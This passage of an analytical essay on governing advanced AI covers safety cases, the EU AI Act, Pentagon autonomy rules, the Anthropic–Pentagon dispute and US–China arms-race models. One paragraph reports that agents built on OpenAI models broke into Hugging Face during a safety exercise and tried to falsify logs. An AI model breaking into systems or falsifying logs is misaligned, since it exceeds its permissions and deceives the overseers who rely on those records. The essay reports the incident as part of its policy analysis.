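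A safety case for renewals might claim that the system rarely makes a dangerous mistake and that a pharmacist catches most of those it does make. If trials show a dangerous-mistake rate below 0.24% and pharmacists miss one in ten, the rate of uncaught dangerous mistakes is below 0.024%. A critic can then challenge a particular step, such as multiplying the two figures, which is valid only if the system's mistakes are no harder for pharmacists to spot than other mistakes. If the system and the pharmacist rely on the same out-of-date record, the pharmacist may miss nearly all the mistakes that record causes.

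The developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to show that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Safety cases are therefore much more useful when someone independent has the time, access and authority to reject them.

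### Liability and human oversight

Liability gives companies a reason to look for faults that regulators haven't thought of, and an insurer may demand better evidence before it covers a system. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. They will also let courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But compensation comes after the harm, and a large error shared across many deployments could cost a company more than it is worth. Knight Capital, for example, needed a rescue by outside investors within days of its 2012 trading software failure.

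To prevent harm, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

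The high-risk list in the Act's Annex III includes AI that decides who gets public benefits, helps judges apply the law, triages emergency patients or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any of these systems.

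Once it applies, Article 14 will require a means of human control, but it will not ensure the conditions that make control work. A stop button would not have helped Spain's grid operators during a collapse that took seconds, and Knight's staff had the power to intervene but made things worse. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army will not have to provide human oversight under Article 14 for an AI that selects its targets, although a hospital will have to for an AI that sorts its emergency patients.

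## Who decides within a country what AGI may be used for

The EU AI Act excludes military systems, so each member state still has to decide which military tasks a machine may perform. In the United States, people publicly disagree about whether the law should reserve some tasks for humans, whether the developer or the government should limit what a system does, and who should build and supervise AGI.

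### Tasks that only people may do

A legislature could list decisions that no machine may make, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It could instead leave officials to review each new system and decide how much human involvement it needs. Or it could add no special rule and rely on the law of armed conflict, which already applies to every weapon.

American policy relies mostly on review, under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Someone can assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate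 by itself.

Three senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before forces use it in operations, the under secretary for acquisition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must also approve it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need". The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to explain each waiver to Congress in writing within 30 days, but doesn't require another report if the waiver lasts longer than planned.

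The word "appropriate" is usefully vague. A ship under missile attack needs a faster weapon than a patrol looking for one gunman, so a single fixed rule would probably be too strict for the ship or too lax for the patrol. But the Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without Congress, which it could not do with a law. People who want no special rule reply that a list would soon be out of date and would bind only the country that obeyed it.

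Exceptions can also weaken a list of prohibited uses. The Department of Homeland Security forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions, if the exception is otherwise lawful. Even without a waiver, an official who approves an AI's recommendation after a glance at the file could claim not to have relied solely on AI.

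### The directive and the fiscal 2027 act

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by late November.

Congress has drafted its own changes in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, the next in a series of annual laws that set Pentagon policy. Basumallik and colleagues compared the House and Senate versions as they stood in July 2026:

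| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year of enactment | The law itself sets out a detailed policy |
| Human role | Procedures must identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force | Repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" in several places |
| Waivers | The Pentagon would decide when it updates the policy | Does not directly address the existing process |

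The final text may differ a lot from both. For the fiscal 2026 act, the two chambers published their compromise only in December, less than two weeks before it became law.

### A weapons rule and a general system

Directive 3000.09 works best for a weapon with a known task. Reviewers of a missile that attacks radars can ask which radars it recognises, test it against them and restrict where commanders may use it. They can't do this for a general model that can both summarise repair records and plan an air raid, because a complete review would have to cover every task anyone might give it.

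A general model can also influence an attack without being part of a weapon. Suppose an AGI ranks 200 buildings for attack, an officer approves the list in ten minutes, and ordinary guided missiles hit the buildings. The directive's senior review would not apply because no autonomous weapon was involved, even though the officer spent an average of three seconds on each building. The directive also excludes cyber tools, so it wouldn't cover an AGI that shut down an enemy's power grid.

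Frequent updates also make it hard for reviews to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month review of the first model would still have been going on when the newer one came out.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions. Clearer definitions would help with drones and missiles, but not with the AGI that ranks buildings.

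Congress has already tried a rule that suits general systems better. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to set the level of assessment by the risk of a model's final use. The same model could then get a light check for drafting letters and a demanding one for choosing targets. However, the duty to assess "major" systems covers only deployed ones with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by 40 planners could be exempt. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to complete the assessments.

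The House's requirement to identify a responsible commander is probably the most useful of these ideas for AGI, because it applies to the decision to use force regardless of what software helped to make it. The officer with the 200 buildings would still have no more time, however. A stronger rule would also specify what that officer must check personally, and would reserve a few decisions, such as a nuclear launch, for humans, however capable the machine is.

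### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic kept its own list of reserved tasks, and its dispute with the Pentagon was about whether a supplier may do so. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest primary account and contains undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the Pentagon started using a special government version in March 2025. By January 2026 the Pentagon's contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

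At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month investigation and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to mass surveillance partly because the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

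The dispute then escalated quickly:

1. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
2. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.
3. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
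4. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.
5. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.
6. Formal notice of the designation followed on 4 March.

The government usually applies a supply-chain designation to a supplier it suspects could spy on or sabotage its systems. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Anthropic as a national security danger and the other as essential. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using the company.

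### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published on weapons was narrower, prohibiting a model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

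This gave OpenAI less say than Anthropic had wanted. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change the directive without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI said it would also rely on technical measures, including running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involving staff with security clearances. These measures could matter more than the contract's wording, because a company that runs a model can see much more of how it is used than one that has only a customer's promise.

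The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But "human involvement" could mean approving every strike or just switching the weapon on, and the two sides were mainly arguing over who would decide what it meant.

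### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
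| Lawful to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Violation of due process? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down that designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled on how far the Pentagon could go in punishing Anthropic after rejecting it as a supplier, and wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another.

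The appeals court gave the government's fears more weight. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These are sensible worries about any large model, so they are a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude one supplier.

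Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract rather than hiding them, as a saboteur would.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending. Morse expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive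 rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Whether a developer may refuse

If an AI company could decide which lawful operations its product supports, it would have a share in military policy, though nobody elected it and voters can't remove its head as they can remove a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, makes a practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses.

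That uncertainty could be dangerous, because a commander planning a rescue can't stop to ask a company's lawyers whether a drone counts as autonomous. A contract can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by clearly defining the prohibited uses and providing a quick way to settle doubtful cases.

The best argument for the developer is that an act can be lawful because nobody expected it to become possible. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to turn such data into a detailed profile of one person. Profiling 300 million people would take 3 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.5 million analysts. No agency could have done this, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. A general model could make it feasible without any change in the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse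 lists briefs supporting Anthropic from groups including civil-liberties organisations, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Even so, a developer is a poor long-term substitute for a legislature. The developer can abandon its limits under commercial pressure, and a customer it refuses can go to a competitor. Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to prepare to adopt the most advanced models quickly "from multiple vendors". If four companies offered models of similar quality, the Pentagon could easily replace one that refused, so the refusal would protect few people.

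If only one company had AGI, its refusal could stop a whole class of operations. This would make the company's limits on use far more effective, but also far harder to reconcile with democratic government. A temporary refusal that gave Congress time to close a gap in the law would be easier to justify than a permanent veto.

An "all lawful uses" clause is also weaker when the model is general. A contract can remove a developer's written limits, but training still shapes how the model handles cases nobody foresaw, including whether it objects to an order. Anthropic says the Pentagon's lawyers eventually focused on this point and argued that the company could alter Claude before each new version. Any developer could do the same with its own models. A government that wants to control this behaviour would have to test each version, specify how the model should behave when it doubts an order,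 or train the model itself.

That leaves a better division of roles than either side's position in February. Congress would decide which uses are forbidden, the Pentagon would choose among the lawful ones, and a developer could decline to sell without facing a ban on all its military business. Developers would still have to disclose what their models are likely to refuse, because commanders need to know before an operation starts.

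### Private companies, licences or a state project

The government has so far left private companies to build advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

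Voluntary terms can be put in place quickly, because six companies can adopt them without waiting for Congress and revise them when a new model behaves unexpectedly. But a company will find them hardest to keep when they conflict most with its commercial interests, for example when an audit would delay a release and a competitor is about to launch. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient. American accounting had this problem until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

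A law could give AI auditors a similar supervisor. It could also require a licence to train or operate the most capable models, and let a public body inspect them and suspend their use. Nuclear power offers a precedent. A 1946 law made nuclear technology a government monopoly, and a 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. Companies then did most of the work, but a public body could refuse them a licence.

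AGI would be harder to license than a reactor because its uses cross so many agencies, and the licensing body would need to understand medicine, banking, hacking and war. As a workable compromise, one agency might test each model's general abilities while existing regulators approve particular uses. Legislation is also slow, and it could weaken existing rules. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York already require some transparency from developers, and that the fiscal 2027 act could include another attempt to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, companies would be bound by little more than their voluntary promises.

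### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a more ambitious proposal, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than create a secret government laboratory. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put them ahead of other orders.

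A state project could protect its models from theft better than a company with thousands of customers could. It could also put one official in charge and spare developers the commercial pressure to release a model too early. If AGI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, it seems odd to let whichever company raises the most capital build it.

The comparison between a national AGI project and the Manhattan Project has several weaknesses. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were trying to build, and a test in the desert showed that they had succeeded. There is no agreement on what would count as AGI, so a project to build it could claim success early or continue indefinitely. Unlike a bomb, a general model has many civilian uses, and the companies that know how to build one already serve civilian users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr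 Wang, objects that such a project would provoke rivals, especially China, into retaliating.

The strongest objection to a government building its own AGI may be about who controls it within the country. If the same government built AGI, used it and judged whether it was safe, nobody outside the government could refuse to supply it, and few could test the system. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In July 1945, about 70 of its scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. A law could require outside inspectors and reports to Congress from the start, but secrecy would make both less effective.

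Congress has not funded the commission's programme. The government's closest effort is probably the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project. It combines the Energy Department's computers and data, and its stated aim is to speed up scientific research rather than build AGI.

### A committee and a Force

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI in the armed forces. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, required it to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The enacted version mentions AGI several times but, unlike the Senate bill before it, doesn't define the term. The committee must forecast how AGI might develop, study what adversaries may do with it and write a policy for adopting it. That policy must include guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision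 making", though only "to the extent practical". The committee must also consider whether people can override the system.

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and most other named members are deputy heads of the armed services or officials who buy technology, run intelligence or control budgets. The list doesn't include the Pentagon's chief lawyer or the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Hegseth can add them, but without them the people writing the policy would mostly be those who want to use the technology.

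Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on its plans. The committee has no budget or staff of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part, which will give outsiders a chance to judge the work. The committee continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to write another report.

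Such bodies can easily lapse. GAO found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Hegseth's January strategy also gives officials little reason to wait for a committee. Its position is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting a system to do what people intend). His new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, will build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

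Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's position gives the Force seniority that the Pentagon's committee lacks, so it can settle disputes between agencies. But he also oversees agencies that would be among the main users of AGI for surveillance.

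The Force has 120 days to report, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. That is the day after the Pentagon committee's deadline. The two bodies could therefore recommend different rules for the same systems, and neither can make law. If both leave open who may forbid a use of AGI, that will still depend on contracts, directives that the Pentagon can waive, and courts that have so far disagreed.

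## Racing, slowing down or agreeing on limits between states

Congress could forbid the Pentagon to let an AGI choose targets, but it has no authority over the Chinese or Russian armed forces. A government deciding whether to limit its own systems therefore has to guess what its rivals will do, and whether it would notice if they broke a promise. Whether it races, slows down or seeks an agreement depends largely on how big an advantage it thinks the first state to build AGI would get, and how likely it thinks the builders are to lose control of it.

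### Two tables of payoffs

Suppose states A and B must each choose between racing to build AGI and holding back. Let v be the advantage a state gets by racing alone, which is also what its rival loses. L is the harm each state would suffer if someone lost control of an AGI. The probability of that is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do. A race that neither wins costs each of them c. If mutual restraint counts as zero, the other payoffs are:

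- racing alone: v − p₁L
- holding back while the rival races: −v − p₁L
- racing together: −c − p₂L

Take v = 10, L = 100 and c = 2. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely might put p₁ at 2% and p₂ at 4%. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| Low risk of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| A races | 8, −12 | −6, −6 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −6 instead of −12 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets −6, when each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

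Now suppose both governments put p₁ at 15% and p₂ at 20%, and nothing else changes.

| High risk of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| A races | −5, −25 | −22, −22 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one results depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's average payoff is −25(1 − q) from holding back and −5q − 22(1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better when q is above 37.5%.

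The trust A needs in B rises quickly with the size of the prize, v. If v is 14 instead of 10 in the high-risk case, A has to be at least 87.5% sure that B will hold back. Once v passes 15, racing is A's better choice whatever B does, as in the low-risk table. If v is below 7, holding back is better even against a rival that races.

The two governments may also hold different beliefs. If A believes the low-risk table, it will race. B may believe the high-risk table and prefer mutual restraint, but it will also race if it expects A to. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race. The numbers in the tables are invented, and real states can slow down in some fields and speed up in others, but a state's beliefs about the danger and about what the other state will do would matter with other numbers too.

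### What Washington and Beijing believe

Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump as telling reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". If he means this literally, he puts a very high value on winning (v), and only a very large risk of losing control would make him hold back.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, is more doubtful. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and examines how it would change the competition between the United States and China. It concludes that neither country would become dominant just by building AGI. A country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might not always succeed. CNAS also counts large-scale loss of control among the five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new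 military capabilities and political effects. A planner who accepted this analysis would lower v and raise p₁ and p₂.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July and tried to falsify logs. The incident shows that developers can lose control of their systems, but it gives little evidence of how often that would lead to catastrophe.

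China may not be racing for AGI in the way many Americans assume. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If so, the United States could start a race by assuming one is already under way. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

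CNAS divides the future into four phases, and states would face different temptations in each. While both states are pursuing AGI, they face roughly the choice in the tables. When one is close to achieving it, its rival has the strongest reason to interfere, and the leader has a reason to skip tests. If only one state has AGI, it may want to use its advantage before the other catches up. Once both have it, much of the danger comes from accidents and from systems that react to each other faster than people can follow.

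The report's recommendations show how tense the middle phases could be. CNAS wants the US government to create diplomatic channels with China, but also to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners can read the same report and prepare in the same way. CNAS adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight.

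### Speed, sabotage, slowdown or prohibition

The Trump administration's main answer is to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead could also leave time for caution, since a country two years ahead could use one year for testing and still finish first. But a government that fears its rival will rarely feel far enough ahead to take that year. A lead may also be easy to lose, because a spy can copy a trained model's files.

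Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed deterrence instead. If one state bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, attack power supplies and data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation because large data centres are so vulnerable. In the low-risk table, sabotage that stopped nine bids in ten would cut the average gain for a state racing alone from 8 to 0.8, before counting the loss of the wrecked data centres.

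Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on a threat to strike first against a project that may look like ordinary business, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 critique by Jason Ross Arnold, identifies this difficulty. A state that recognised a rival's bid for AI dominance too late would fail to stop it, and one that mistook ordinary work for such a bid might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Clear red lines and agreed inspections would reduce both dangers, but states that could agree on those might not need to threaten each other's projects.

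Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since emphasized loss of control more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his 22 November essay, in which he finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. He wants researchers to leave the "default path".

A third proposal is to slow down together. Employees of AI companies called for this in a letter in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Slower development would give researchers more time to find faults, which would lower p₁ and p₂.

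If only some developers slow down, the rest gain an advantage. Companies that agree to delay products may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's help. According to Frudd, Trump said after the November summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Even a slowdown that everyone joined would favor the leader over the follower. If China is a year behind and both countries halve their pace, China will take two years to reach where the United States is now. Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return, such as access to better chips.

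A fourth group wants to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. Under such a ban, countries could still use narrow AI and perhaps even AGI, so they would keep most of the benefits of AI without competing to build its most dangerous form.

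The statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree, and at what level of ability development must stop. An AGI that could do AI research might produce superintelligence before anyone had met to discuss it, so an effective ban might have to stop development earlier and give up some of those benefits. A ban is also most likely to break down when v is high, because if leaders think the first superintelligence would decide everything, each will fear that the other is building one in secret.

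Each of these proposals can be combined with at least one of the others, and the Trump administration is already moving fast while holding talks. The case for slowing down looks strongest to anyone who takes the high-risk table seriously, but both states would have to slow down, and neither will do so for long unless it can verify that the other is doing the same.

### Checking chips and data centres

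Checking matters partly because states choose more than once. In the low-risk table, a state that breaks an agreement gains 8 in that round, but its rival then races too, which costs each of them 6 in every later round. If the chance of another round after each one is d, a cheat can expect d ÷ (1 − d) more rounds. Cheating stops paying when

6 × d ÷ (1 − d) > 8, or d > 57%

Restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side detects cheating quickly, but not if the first side to cheat wins outright, because then there are no later rounds in which to punish it.

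A limit on the largest training runs is the easiest kind to check. Such runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips working for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a large town. Yonadav Shavit set out a system for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.
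2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on.
3. Developers keep a record of how they trained each large model.
4. Inspectors take the records from a random sample of chips and check that they match a training run the developer has declared.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Sampling registered chips would not detect a forbidden run on unregistered chips in an undeclared building. Finding those chips would take satellite images, electricity records, informants and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

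American export controls may make a register of chips harder to compile. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, that the Commerce Department tightened access further in mid-November, and that Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the H200 because the Chinese are trying to build their own chips. A register is easiest to keep when a few companies supply everyone. If the controls lead China to make more of its own chips, only China will be able to count them.

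Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given result requires. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 310 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. They may therefore be able to check limits on development for some years, but not indefinitely. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. This would be useful with or without a treaty.

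Limits on use are much harder to check. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a state can use the same chips in the same building to plan bus routes or air raids. A drone that a pilot steers by radio may look identical to one that picks its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other. The best evidence would be in military records, which no state wants to show its enemies. An inspector who understood a missile's software well enough to confirm that a person must approve each shot might also learn how to defeat the missile. States could agree to preserve sealed records and give them to a neutral body after a suspicious attack, but that would expose a violation only after people had died.

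Unfortunately, nearly all the existing talks about military AI concern its use.

### Promises about nuclear and other military decisions

The clearest promise to limit military AI covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. The following month, the US Congress passed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle that people have to act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

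Both texts would cover an AGI because they concern the decision, whatever technology is involved. But neither would stop an AGI from influencing what the president believes. If an AGI reported 300 incoming missiles and recommended an immediate launch, and the president agreed after four minutes, that would still count as human control under the Lima statement.

Neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm that the promise is being kept. The promise may last anyway, because leaders seldom want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a leader who fears being killed in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

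A much broader promise may have followed on 19 November 2026, when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne and Frudd report these words, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions.

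The two halves of Bessent's statement also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a warship's automated missile defence, since "SI" in American official language means all AI. Neither government is likely to have meant that. "Major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign, in which case an AGI could choose every target after a president had approved the war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

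Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is hard to believe if faster decisions win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding between Trump and Xi but wants a clear definition of which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also wants concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, which would give negotiators something more precise to discuss than "involvement".

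### The weapons convention

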